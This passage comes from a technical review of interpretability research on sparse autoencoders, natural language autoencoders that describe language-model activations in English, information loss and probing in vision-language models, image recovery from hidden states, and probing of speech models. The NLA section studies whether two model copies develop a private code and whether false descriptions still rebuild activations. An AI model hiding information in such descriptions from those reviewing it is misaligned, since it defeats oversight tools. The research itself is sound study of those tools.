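where pᵢ is how often the feature occurs and Lᵢ is the loss on that feature with nᵢ latents. Suppose hue matters in one image in ten, and another hue latent would lower the loss on those images by 0.001. The average gain is 0.0001. A particular kind of fracture might appear in one image in 100,000, and giving it a first latent might lower the loss there by 0.9. The average gain is only 0.000009, so the SAE does better by tiling hue more finely and never learning about the fracture.

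Michaud and colleagues assumed that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a manifold is proportional to n^−β, where n is the number of latents representing it. If β is smaller than α, the number of features the SAE discovers grows more slowly than its dictionary. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold with a small β and all the others were simple on-or-off features. An SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million of them.

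Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. Their best evidence against it comes from manifolds whose strength varies, so that the points fill a ring instead of lying on a thin circle. SAEs trained on these stopped improving once they had about two latents per dimension, just enough to have one for each direction along each axis.

The reason may be that whether a latent fires depends on a point's length as well as its direction. If every point has length 1, a latent that fires when w · x is above 0.9 covers about 26° on either side of its direction. If lengths vary, the same latent fires as far as 63° away for a point of length 2, and never for a point of length 0.5. It can't pick out a narrow arc, so tiling is no longer easy. Colours in photographs also vary in strength, from vivid to nearly grey, and if an encoder stores that strength as length, colours may not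 use up many latents.

The evidence from real networks is mixed. If many latents tile one manifold, their directions should be very close together. Michaud and colleagues found few latents this close in SAEs for a language model, but a considerable share in an SAE with 7,680 latents that they trained on Inception-v1, an image classifier. They caution that these could just be duplicates, since the penalty does little to prevent two latents from representing the same feature.

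### Curves spread across many latents

Real manifolds are more complicated than a single circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined several in Llama-3.1-8B. To study colour, they gave the model about 900 sentences, each containing a hex code, the six-character code that web pages use for a colour. The resulting activations lay near a curved surface, where hue varied around a circle and lightness also varied.

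Hex codes are a notation in Goodman's sense, but the model's activations for similar colours lay close together, as on a colour wheel. When Bhalla and colleagues moved the activations gradually across the surface, the probabilities of colour names in the model's output also changed gradually, so the model uses this arrangement.

They define capture as the ideal case, in which one small group of latents rebuilds the whole manifold. For a group S and a tolerance ε, every point x on the manifold must satisfy

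‖x − Σ zᵢ(x) Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

where the sum runs over the latents in S, Dᵢ is the direction of latent i, and the group is no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold needs. A flat circle needs two by this count, although latents that can't have negative strengths need at least three directions to reach all the way around.

Two other outcomes are possible. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve, and the latents almost never fire together. In dilution, many latents with overlapping stretches fire at once, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

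Bhalla and colleagues first built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The SAE captured these shapes best with about four active latents. With more, redundant latents fired on each point. They then trained five types of SAE on Llama's activations and, for each manifold, added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The variance explained levelled off only after they had added many more latents than the manifold had dimensions. The SAEs still captured the manifold but spread it over many partly redundant latents, an effect called dilution.

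In most SAEs, for example, some of the latents for calendar years fired on years with a particular last digit, and others indicated the decade. You could get the year from the whole group, but someone who looked at only one last-digit latent might conclude that the model groups 1954 with 1964 and 1974 and does not represent 1954 and 1955 as close.

The SAEs in the main experiments explained at least 85% of the variance, and Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE with good reconstruction must preserve the shape of the activations. For recovering content, dilution is therefore mainly a problem with how the latents are read. Someone who names latents one by one will miss the curve, but a decoder that takes the reconstruction x̂ as input may not be affected.

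One remedy is to first find the groups of latents that belong to the same manifold. Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of doing this and got the clearest results by looking at which latents fire together and which exclude each other. The latents' directions were a poor guide, because two latents on opposite sides of a colour wheel can belong to the same manifold. Their method found the groups for colour and temperature without labels, but they describe it as a workaround because many latents respond to several things at once. These results concern text, whereas an image encoder has to represent hue alongside shading, texture and position in the same patch.

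### Activations written out in English

Naming latents is slow and drops their strengths. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) skips the dictionary and uses English text as the code. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models. Each NLA consists of two modified copies of the model whose activations it describes:

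1. The verbalizer receives one activation vector, in the place where a language model normally receives a word, and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor are both trained to reduce the squared difference between the original vector h and the reconstructed one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. This doesn't work for the verbalizer, because it chooses discrete words, so it learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same vector and becomes more likely to write the ones that lead to a smaller error.

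This objective does not require readable English. In early experiments, some runs ended in garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text that produced each activation, and later penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of those summaries.

After training on summaries, the NLAs typically explained 30–40% of the variance, and the full training raised this to 60–80%. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama explained 84–96%, although the models and layers differ too much for a strict comparison. NLAs also lose any information in the overall strength of the activations, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every vector to length 1 before the verbalizer describes it.

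Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the two copies develop a private code, in which the order of the bullet points, for example, stands for something unrelated to their meaning. They shuffled the points, paraphrased the text and translated it into French, and none of these changes much reduced the variance explained. Shortening the description to two or three sentences reduced it considerably, as you would expect if the information is in the content.

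Edited descriptions can also be used to change what the model writes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was finishing a rhyming couplet, the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activations. The model then finished the couplet with a mouse rhyme about half the time.

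But many statements in the descriptions are false. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. As with an image decoder, the broad subject tends to come from the activations, while the prior supplies many of the specifics. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an Alignment Forum post, cites results for Opus 4.6 in which 64% of statements about themes were correct, compared with 28% of those about named things and 24% of those about details.

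Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted statements from the descriptions one at a time. Deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which statements in a given description were false. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

### When false descriptions rebuild the right activations

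*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, October 2026) argues that the training objective can't tell a true description from a useful false one. If the reconstructor returns the right vector, the text must contain enough information to identify that vector, but it may still describe it incorrectly.

Šekrst and Geld apply the same argument to the couplet and similar experiments. In one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a description from "rewarded" to "penalized", and the model's behaviour changed accordingly. They take this as evidence that the description captures a belief of the model. Šekrst and Geld agree that the vector affects the behaviour but argue that it could equally represent the instructions in the prompt or a tendency towards certain answers, because the edit would have the same effect in each case.

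The Alignment Forum post supports the argument with an experiment. It trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, with descriptions of at most 150 tokens. One started from normal summaries by Claude, and the other from statements that Claude was asked to write so that they were related to the text but entirely false.

| Starting summaries | Variance explained at the start | At the end | Accuracy of statements at the start | At the end |
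|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 61% | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 33% | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start reconstructed almost as well as the one with the normal start, though over 99% of its statements were wrong. Even with the normal start, the NLA's statements became less accurate during training while its reconstruction improved. Claude judged the accuracy in both cases and gave partial credit for statements that were partly right.

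Part of the explanation may be that a few true words supply most of the information the reconstructor uses. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to make everything else up, and an NLA trained with only the final paragraph of each summary, the one about the last word, reached 67%. The false statements may also follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood for recipes and another for legal documents, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the falsehood.

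Training doesn't preserve everything in the starting summaries. In one experiment, Claude ended every summary with a call to destroy Carthage, and the NLA dropped the sentence within 100 training steps. A sentence that never changes gives no information about the vector and uses up part of the 150 tokens, but a false statement can be worth keeping if it varies with the input.

The experiment used one small model and far less data than Anthropic did, so the accuracy figures may not carry over to larger NLAs. The NLA for Opus 4.6 was right more often even though it explained less of the variance (61%), which also suggests that variance explained is a poor guide to accuracy.

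A false description will mislead a person who has only the text. Someone who also has the reconstructor can still use it to recover content, by turning the text back into an approximate activation vector and passing that to a decoder. This only requires that the text identify the vector, not that it be true.

In November, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) responded to some of these problems in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They extended NLAs to use activations from several layers and positions at once, and reduced the number of false claims. They also built tests of whether an NLA can reveal information that a model contains but has not output. Every score rose early in training, but longer training lowered some of them, so a description that allows better reconstruction is not always more useful.

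### How much of a picture fits into words

The English text can hold far less information than the vector it describes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, each word can carry at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, so a 100-word description can carry at most about 1,661 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, about 39 times as many. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues allow just under 500 tokens, which raises the limit to about 8,300 bits. Real English carries much less than this because each word is partly predictable from the ones before it.

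The NLAs can explain most of the variance with so few bits because the 4,096 numbers in an activation are far from independent. Much of their variance lies in a limited number of directions, and a few words about the subject of a text probably determine the activation's values along many of them. If the numbers were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, even an ideal code of 1,661 bits could explain only 43% of the variance, from the formula 1 − 2^(−2 · 1661 / 4096). Fine distinctions could easily be lost in the 20–40% of the variance that the NLAs don't explain.

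The details that a verbal description leaves out may be the important ones in a picture. "A woman in a red coat on a wet street" fits thousands of photographs, and a reconstructor could turn it into a vector close to the vectors for all of them. The text would still leave out the exact red and the position of the reflections.

A verbalizer could describe a 224 by 224 image exactly in English by writing out its 150,528 colour values, but at one token per value that would take more than 300 times the token limit. Describing each of the 196 patch tokens separately would help, since 100 words for each could carry up to 325,000 bits in total, or about 27% of the image file's size, but it would be slow. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every vector it reads. At 300 tokens per vector, one layer of one image would take nearly 59,000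 tokens.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLAs on activations from text, and the Qwen experiments also used text, so their results don't show how well the method works on image activations. The method would need changes to work with an encoder such as DINOv2, because the verbalizer and reconstructor start as copies of the model they describe, and DINOv2 doesn't process or generate text. The encoder would have to be connected to a separate language model, and training would have to begin with captions, which usually leave out the exact shades and positions that are hardest to put into words. A vision-language model would be a more natural place to start because it already has a language model that receives image activations.

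## Images inside vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) processes a picture in three stages. A vision encoder turns the picture into patch tokens. A connector, usually a small network, converts these into vectors the same size as the language model's word embeddings. The language model then processes these image tokens together with the user's question and writes an answer.

If a model answers incorrectly, it may have lost the necessary detail at any of these stages, or kept it throughout but not used it. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a photograph of a row of digits in which the fifth is an 8. When asked for the fifth number, the VLM LLaVA answered "18". Researchers can't tell from the answer alone whether or where LLaVA lost the 8, so they have to look at the activations at each stage.

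### How much room the connector leaves

LLaVA's connector passes each patch token through a two-layer network and keeps the number of tokens the same. Qwen2.5-VL's connector merges each group of four neighbouring tokens into one. Idefics2 uses attention to condense the whole image into 64 tokens.

| Model | Numbers from the encoder | Numbers after the connector | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576 × 1,024 = 589,824 | 576 × 4,096 = 2,359,296 | 4 times as many |
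| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 × 1,280 = 737,280 | 144 × 3,584 = 516,096 | 30% fewer |
| Idefics2 | 576 × 1,152 = 663,552 | 64 × 4,096 = 262,144 | 60% fewer |

If encoder outputs could vary freely, the dimension argument would mean that the connectors of Qwen2.5-VL and Idefics2 must map some different outputs to the same image tokens. Real encoder outputs can't vary freely because they all come from pictures, so the table shows only where information loss is likely. LLaVA's connector has enough dimensions to preserve everything, but it could still lose some information.

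Li and colleagues first tested whether images that are similar before the connector are still similar after it. They averaged each image's tokens into one vector and found its k nearest neighbours among the other images, once before the connector and once after:

overlap = (number of neighbours on both lists) / k

For LLaVA and Idefics2, the overlap was around 50%, and the highest figure was 61.6%. For Qwen2.5-VL, it was only about 10%.

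Overlap can be low even when no information is lost. Suppose images A, B and C have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so A's nearest neighbour is B. If a connector multiplies the first number by 10, B moves to (10, 0) and A's nearest neighbour becomes C. A's overlap for k = 1 is then zero, yet dividing the first number by 10 restores every vector exactly. Conversely, a connector could delete a faint detail from every image without changing any image's neighbours.

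Qwen2.5-VL's connector seems to rearrange image information in a useful way. Li and colleagues used photographs of birds to search for others of the same species. The top five results included a correct match in 11.7% of searches using vectors from before the connector and 26.4% using vectors from after it. A connector can't add information about the bird, so it must have made the existing information about species easier to use. The same figure fell from 21.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2, whose connectors could have either lost information or made it harder to use. Li and colleagues say that they use "information loss" broadly, and that some of what they measure may be a difference in representation rather than a true loss.

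### Rebuilding the encoder's output

For a more direct test, Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the encoder's patch tokens from the connector's output. On COCO photographs, its average error was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL.

Li and colleagues had rescaled the vectors using their mean and standard deviation, so if the errors are mean squared errors per number, they roughly equal the fraction of variance unexplained. In that case, LLaVA's connector preserves at least 91% of the variance in the encoder's output, and Idefics2's preserves at least 20%. We can learn almost nothing about Qwen2.5-VL's connector from its figure, because the network trained to undo it did no better than predicting the mean. That network's error was 1.069 on all five datasets, as you would expect if its output didn't depend on its input.

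A better network could probably recover much more. Qwen2.5-VL's connector turns each group of four tokens, or 5,120 numbers, into 3,584. If the connector kept 3,584 equally important directions and dropped the rest, a good network could reduce the error to 0.3.

The comparison with LLaVA also isn't fair, because Li and colleagues used a simple three-layer network for LLaVA and a transformer for the other two. When they tried a transformer on LLaVA, the error on one set of photographs rose from 0.050 to 0.237, even though the connector's output was the same. They acknowledge that they can't separate what the connector lost from what the second network failed to learn.

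Comparing different images in the same VLM avoids this problem, since the connector and the reader stay the same. Li and colleagues took the quarter of COCO images with the highest reconstruction errors and the quarter with the lowest, and scored the VLM's captions by how well they agreed with captions written by people:

| Model | Caption score, highest errors | Caption score, lowest errors |
|---|---|---|
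| LLaVA | 74.0 | 87.0 |
| Idefics2 | 40.8 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.5 | 13.6 |

The connector may not be the cause, because a cluttered photograph could be harder both to reconstruct and to caption.

Their results on VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind and partially sighted people, are better evidence. The photographs come with questions and an outline of the area that contains each answer. LLaVA was less accurate when the reconstruction error was high inside the outlined area, but more accurate when it was high elsewhere. If difficult photographs were the whole explanation, high error in either area should have accompanied lower accuracy. Idefics2 did show that pattern, and Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear link.

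In the photograph of the digits, patches showing the 8 were among the ten with the largest errors. The connector may have lost information about the 8, or encoded it in an unusual form that neither the second network nor the language model could decode.

Li and colleagues also trained a decoder to turn LLaVA's vectors into pixels. Its squared error was 0.213 before the connector and 0.244 after it, and the outlines in the pictures looked similar. The researchers call this test inconclusive, partly because the decoder may have been too weak.

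### Right inside, wrong in words

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs with their own vision encoders on six tasks, including judging depth and matching points between two photographs. The encoders' activations often contained enough information to give the right answer when the VLMs' written answers were close to chance.

Fu and colleagues read out the visual information at every layer of the language model and got about the same accuracy as from the encoder, which suggests that the poor performance was not due to the information deteriorating on its way through. Adjusting the prompt helped only a little. They then retrained the encoder, the connector and the language model separately, and retraining the language model helped most.

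In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They used the image tokens' value vectors, which later tokens receive when they attend to the image. The image usually comes before the question, and tokens can only attend to earlier tokens, so these vectors don't depend on the question.

They gave a VLM multiple-choice questions and also answered them directly from the value vectors, by picking the option most similar to the reference. The readout's total accuracy in the table is derived from their other figures.

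| Task | Options | VLM right | Readout right | Only readout right | Only VLM right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point | 4 | 36.0% | 41.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Match an art style | 2 | 53.8% | 81.1% | 33.3% | 6.0% |
| Find the more similar image | 2 | 79.3% | 91.1% | 18.5% | 6.7% |

On art style, the VLM answered 53.8% of questions correctly, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, while the value vectors gave the right answer on 81.1%. The value vectors were right and the VLM wrong on 33.3% of questions, but this figure somewhat overstates the problem, because guessing would also be right on half of the VLM's mistakes, or 23.1% of all questions. The 27.3-point difference in accuracy is a better measure.

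Liu and colleagues also followed the visual information through LLaVA-OneVision, a later relative of LLaVA. On six tasks of outlining objects or matching points, the best value vectors did better than the connector's output. For matching points on objects of the same kind, the score rose from 36.9 to 46.1. The language model must therefore have made existing information easier to use, but picking the best result from all the layers biases the comparison in its favor. For outlining objects, scores peaked at about the middle layers and then dropped steeply.

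LLaVA-OneVision's developers used a copy of SigLIP as its encoder and trained that copy further as part of the VLM. The original SigLIP outperformed the connector's output on all six tasks and the best value vectors on three of the four outlining tasks. The extra training and the connector seem to have made some visual detail harder to use, and the language model didn't always make up for this.

### Do pictures need names?

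Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, suggest that VLMs do badly on these tasks because they turn whatever they can into words. A bicycle pedal has a familiar name, but the joint between two tubes of the frame doesn't. Their readout compared the hidden states at the marked places in the two images and picked the closest match. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, with four options per question:

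| What it had to match | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points with names | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Points without names | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Familiar shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Random squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |

Written reasoning made the model much worse at matching squiggles, apparently because it described them incorrectly. In Goodman's terms, the written reasoning was in effect a attempt to replace a picture with characters. The word "star" picks out one shape from a small set, but a phrase such as "a wavy loop with a bump" fits many different squiggles.

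Models got better at matching the squiggles when Shahgir and colleagues taught them made-up names for the shapes. Training the models directly on the matching task helped even more, and they then relied less on anything resembling a name, so VLMs can learn to compare shapes without words.

Zhang (*Seen but Unsaid*, 2026) disputes that names explain the gap. The readout has an advantage because it is given the locations of the reference and the four options, while the VLM has to find them. The squiggles were also exact copies of each other, so matching them from the encoder's output is almost trivial. Zhang instead trained a probe on the hidden state at the position where the model produces its answer, so the probe had access to the same information as the model's output.

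On this fairer test, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% of the squiggle questions correctly and the probe got 64%. (The VLM's score is lower than in the table above because Zhang used a different question format.) Some of the gap could come from the model preferring certain answer letters, such as A over D. After Zhang corrected for that, the gap was still 21.3 percentage points for squiggles and 19.0 for familiar shapes. Names made both the model and the probe more accurate, but hardly changed the gap.

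To check whether the model used the information the probe had found, Zhang removed or amplified that information in the hidden state. Neither change altered the model's accuracy by more than 0.2 points, so the output didn't depend on the information, even though the right answer had often reached the last position.

Matching points between photographs of different objects, such as two bicycles, failed at an earlier stage. Qwen3-VL-8B got 43.8% right and the probe got 43.3%, so there was no sign that the last position held right answers the model didn't give. A readout from the image tokens was 16.3 points more accurate than the probe, so the language model had the information to match the points but didn't carry it forward to the last position.

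Zhang then tried to repair this. Attention in each layer consists of several units, called heads, that work in parallel. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 32 heads carried out most of the comparison between the second image and the first. Retraining only such heads, about 0.02% of a model's parameters, raised accuracy on the photographs by 25 to 28 points. The encoder and connector stayed the same, so their output must already have contained the information needed for the additional correct answers, which is strong evidence of reader failure.

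*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a repair that needs no training. The repair uses the model's attention in deep layers to find the part of the image that matters for the question, then masks the image to highlight that part. This made several families of VLMs more accurate.

The same gap appears for quantities that vary continuously. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) found that VLMs without special training were bad at judging the slant of a surface from its texture. However, linear probes on the averaged vision tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-3B predicted two measures of slant with R² values of 0.83 and 0.99. If the slants were spread evenly over 60 degrees, an R² of 0.99 would mean a typical error of less than 2 degrees.

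So a VLM's failure to describe a detail in a picture is weak evidence that the detail is gone. Sometimes, though, the detail is missing. Points on a bicycle and the slant of a surface are large features, but a connector that condenses a page of small print into 64 tokens may well lose some of the letters, and retraining the language model could not recover them.

### What the language model can make up for

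The language model can sometimes do work that the encoder would normally do. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, using parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear. A patch of fur is hard to identify by itself, so the patch tokens have to exchange information before one of them can represent an ear.

They took the hidden state for each patch and used the language model's last step to turn it into a ranking of words, a technique called the logit lens. They then scored how high the right word came:

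score = 1 − log(rank) / log(vocabulary size)

LLaVA and a similar model, BakLLaVA, scored around 0.8 or more on average. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words, a score of 0.8 means that "ear" ranks about eighth.

Takishita and colleagues then cut off the patches that showed the part from the rest of the image. Doing this in both the encoder and the language model sharply lowered the scores. Doing it only in the language model made little difference, so the encoder had normally already brought in most of the information needed from the rest of the image. But when they did it only in the encoder, the scores largely recovered as the tokens passed through the language model, especially in the largest version of LLaVA.

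This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because the other tokens still carried information about the rest of the cat to the language model. Some of the recovery may also have come from a prior, since a patch on top of a cat's head is likely to show an ear.

### How much the answer depends on the image

A probe measures what someone could read from the activations, which may be more than the model uses. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) instead measured how much a VLM uses the image. They gave the model a text and its image and calculated the loss, which is the average negative log probability the model assigns to each correct token of the text. They repeated this with a plain grey image and with the real image after shuffling its patches.

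information from the patches alone = loss with grey image − loss with shuffled image

information from their layout = loss with shuffled image − loss with real image

The two add up to the total benefit of the image. This works like V-information, with the language model as the only allowed reader.

Ge and colleagues trained small language models that received patches of pixels through a single linear layer, with no vision encoder. They compared these with an otherwise identical model that received images through a frozen SigLIP2 encoder. On scanned documents, the layout improved predictions by 0.70 nats per token with the encoder and 0.06 without it. A gain of 0.70 nats makes the correct token about twice as probable on average, while 0.06 makes it about 6% more probable.

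Shuffling the patches made the two kinds of model perform almost equally well on five of six types of image. The encoder's advantage therefore came from how the patches fit together, which matters most for reading text. When the models had to produce digits that appeared in a document, the model with the encoder got 62% right with a grey image, by guessing from the surrounding text, and 90% with the real document. Without the encoder, the real document improved accuracy by only 2 to 3 percentage points.

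The encoder had already learned to turn pixels into something a language model can use, which the models without an encoder had not learned to do. Smaller patches didn't fix this, so it is less likely that the problem was the linear layer blurring the digits. Much larger models without an encoder, such as Gemma 4 12B, do learn to use layout. They gained 0.53 to 0.76 nats on the same documents, compared with 0.65 to 0.82 for recent models with an encoder.

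The visual skills that a VLM learns seem to depend on having an actual image. Singh, He and Linzen (2026) found in *A Failure of Imagination* that Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral counted rectangles and trapeziums far better from a picture than from the coordinates of the shapes' edges. Given only the coordinates, the models did no better than similar models without vision training.

### Pictures from deep inside the language model

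Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inverting the Hidden* that a recognisable picture can be recovered from hidden states two thirds of the way through a language model, after the image has passed through the encoder, the connector and more than 20 layers trained to predict words. They were studying a privacy risk that arises when a phone runs the first part of a VLM and a server runs the rest. The server receives hidden states instead of the user's photograph, and people may assume that this keeps the photograph private.

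They trained a decoder on hidden states taken after 24 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 36 layers and after 21 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32, then tested it on new photographs. Each cell gives PSNR (in decibels) and SSIM.

| Photographs | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 19.23 / 0.626 | 19.24 / 0.639 |
| Flowers | 17.08 / 0.463 | 17.51 / 0.488 |
| Everyday scenes | 17.39 / 0.480 | 16.61 / 0.450 |

These scores correspond to typical pixel errors of about 28 brightness levels for faces and 34 to 38 for the rest. The reconstructions kept the layout and the main colours. The faces may have scored better partly because faces resemble one another, which lets the decoder's prior fill in more of the image.

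Jin and colleagues also recovered the users' written questions. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they recovered 99% of the questions about everyday scenes word for word, at the same depth at which the recovered scenes were off by about 34 levels per pixel. A decoder that comes close enough to a question gets its exact tokens, as with a musical score, but there is no similar threshold at which a recovered picture becomes exact.

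Reconstruction gradually got worse with depth. For faces in Qwen3-VL-8B, the typical error was about 21 levels after the first layer of the language model, 28 after 24 layers and 33 after the last. Most of the error was therefore already present after the first layer, and came from the encoder, the connector or the decoder. Limited capacity can't explain the error in LLaVA-1.5-7B, because the image tokens contain about seven times as many numbers as the image.

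Jin and colleagues also found that attributes of the faces, such as smiling or wearing glasses, remained detectable through the last layer. They trained linear probes for ten attributes and scored them so that guessing would get 50%. The probes for Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 82% after the first layer and 77% after the last. A separate classifier, applied to the reconstructed faces, identified the attributes with at least 84% accuracy at every depth, compared with 94% on the original photographs. The 84% figure is less impressive than it looks, because some attributes, such as moustaches, are rare and a classifier can usually get them right by predicting that they are absent.

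They also give a mathematical condition for recovering a property like smiling. Suppose a small change in the property always changes the hidden states in a way that no change in brightness, pose or anything else could cancel. Then the property can be recovered for images close to a given one, and

error in the property ≤ error in the hidden states / γ

for small errors. Here γ is the smallest effect that a change of one unit in the property has on the hidden states, after subtracting whatever the other changes could imitate. A large γ means that recovery is stable, like the constant c in the bi-Lipschitz bound. Their estimates of γ were positive at every depth they tested. But they only subtracted the effects of brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and sharpness, so a change in pose might still cancel some of the properties.

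Fine detail was much harder to recover. Jin and colleagues adjusted their reconstructions to match the original hidden states more closely, which reduced the mismatch by 61% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 54% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. But the edges in the pictures improved by only 0.17 and 0.02 decibels, respectively. Jin and colleagues suggest that many different versions of the fine detail may produce nearly the same hidden states, as with metamers.

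That may be right, but the test was too restricted to show it. The adjustments could change each picture by only about 2.5 brightness levels on average, while the typical error for faces was about 28 levels. Even perfect adjustments of that size would have raised the PSNR of a typical face by less than 1 decibel.

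## Voice, accent and noise in audio models

A speech recogniser converts a voice, which varies continuously, into a transcript made of discrete symbols. Engineers train it to output only the transcript, so there is no obvious reason for its activations to preserve the speaker's accent or the sound of a dog barking in the background.

Whisper is a speech recogniser from OpenAI, trained on 680,000 hours of speech in many languages. Its encoder turns each second of sound into 50 vectors, and a second network generates text from them. In Whisper-small, each vector has 768 numbers, so the encoder produces 38,400 numbers per second of sound, compared with 16,000 measurements per second in the recording. The vectors could therefore hold much more information than the words alone.

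Developers train neural audio codecs to allow reconstruction, which makes them a useful comparison for Whisper. A codec turns sound into vectors, replaces these with entries from fixed lists to save space, and uses its own decoder to turn the result back into sound. An accent in a codec's activations is therefore unsurprising. If Whisper's activations also contain one, learning to transcribe didn't remove it.

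Some of the loss happens before the sound reaches the network, as with resized photographs. Sound stored at 16,000 measurements per second can't include frequencies above 8 kHz. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, found that a classifier could pick the right speaker out of 100 half the time using only frequencies from 20 to 24 kHz. But when 45 listeners rated how similar two recordings of the same person sounded, the average was 4.45 out of 5 without frequencies above 8 kHz and 4.44 with them. Classifiers can likewise use traces of JPEG compression in photographs that people don't notice.

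### What probes find in a recogniser

Probes can read much more than words from Whisper's encoder. Zhou and colleagues tried to identify the speaker, *Beyond Transcription* (2025) covers accent and background noise, and *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) covers speaking style. The guessing column assumes all options are equally common.

| What the probe predicted | Options | Guessing | Best accuracy | Encoder layer |
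|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 20 | 5% | 97.5% | 3 of 6 |
| Accent | 4 | 25% | 97.0% | 22 of 32 |
| Clean or noisy recording | 2 | 50% | 90.0% | 27 of 32 |
| Speaking style | 7 | 14% | About 83% | Last of 32 |

The speaker probe was still 92.0% accurate at the last layer, but telling twenty speakers apart is an easy test. With 98 speakers, the accuracy of probes on WavLM, a model trained on speech without transcripts, fell from about 97% in the early layers to about 76% in the last few.

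*Heard but Not Heeded* also uses a score called CKA to compare how Whisper's activations are arranged for different styles. CKA was between 0.92 and 1.00 for every pair of styles, where 1 means the same arrangement, but the probe's accuracy still rose from 51% to 83% through the encoder. Activations can score near 1 and still differ by style because CKA is unaffected by constant shifts. If whispering moved every activation vector by the same small amount, CKA would stay at 1, but a probe could still detect the whispering.

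Pitch, which varies continuously, becomes harder to recover towards the end of Whisper's encoder. In *Speaking Clearly*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a linear probe to predict pitch from the model's activations. The correlation between predicted and true pitch fell from 0.78 in the middle of the encoder to 0.58 at the end, so the share of variance the probe could explain fell from about 61% to 34%.

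*Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) reports the sharpest drop in speaker identification, in a language model that takes in sound without a separate encoder. A linear probe identified the speaker 99.7% of the time at layer 6, 1.6% at layer 24 and 0.4% at layer 48, compared with 0.2% for guessing. Gender remained almost perfectly readable to the end. Gender takes only one bit, while picking one speaker out of 500 takes about nine, so the model could easily keep gender and lose the speaker's identity. It could also have kept the identity in a form that a linear probe can't read.

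### Latents for laughter and whispering

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper-small and HuBERT. HuBERT learned from speech without transcripts by predicting labels for hidden stretches of it. For training the SAEs, they used about 2,800 hours of audio, roughly 40% speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds. Each SAE had 6,144 latents, about 50 of which fired on each vector.

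Because training starts from random weights, Aparin and colleagues repeated it to see whether the same latents would appear. They counted two latents as a match if both fired in more than half of the moments when either did. They report that over 50% matched, but for HuBERT this was true in only two of the five layers they list. On recorded speech, the share was 7% in layer 1, 48% in layer 7, 70% in layer 10 and 51% in layer 12. At most 3% of latents matched between HuBERT and Whisper, so a dictionary learned from one model is little use for describing the other.

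Some individual latents track sounds that never appear in a transcript. Both models have latents for laughter, sighs and sneezes, and HuBERT has one for whispering. The latents match these sounds only loosely. The best whispering latent had an F1 score of 0.6, which it would get if it fired on 60% of the whispered clips and 60% of the clips it fired on were whispered. Aparin and colleagues also had a captioning model describe the sounds that made latents fire, which produced labels such as ringing alarms, birdsong and guitar. They found no reliable latent for breathing or animal noises.

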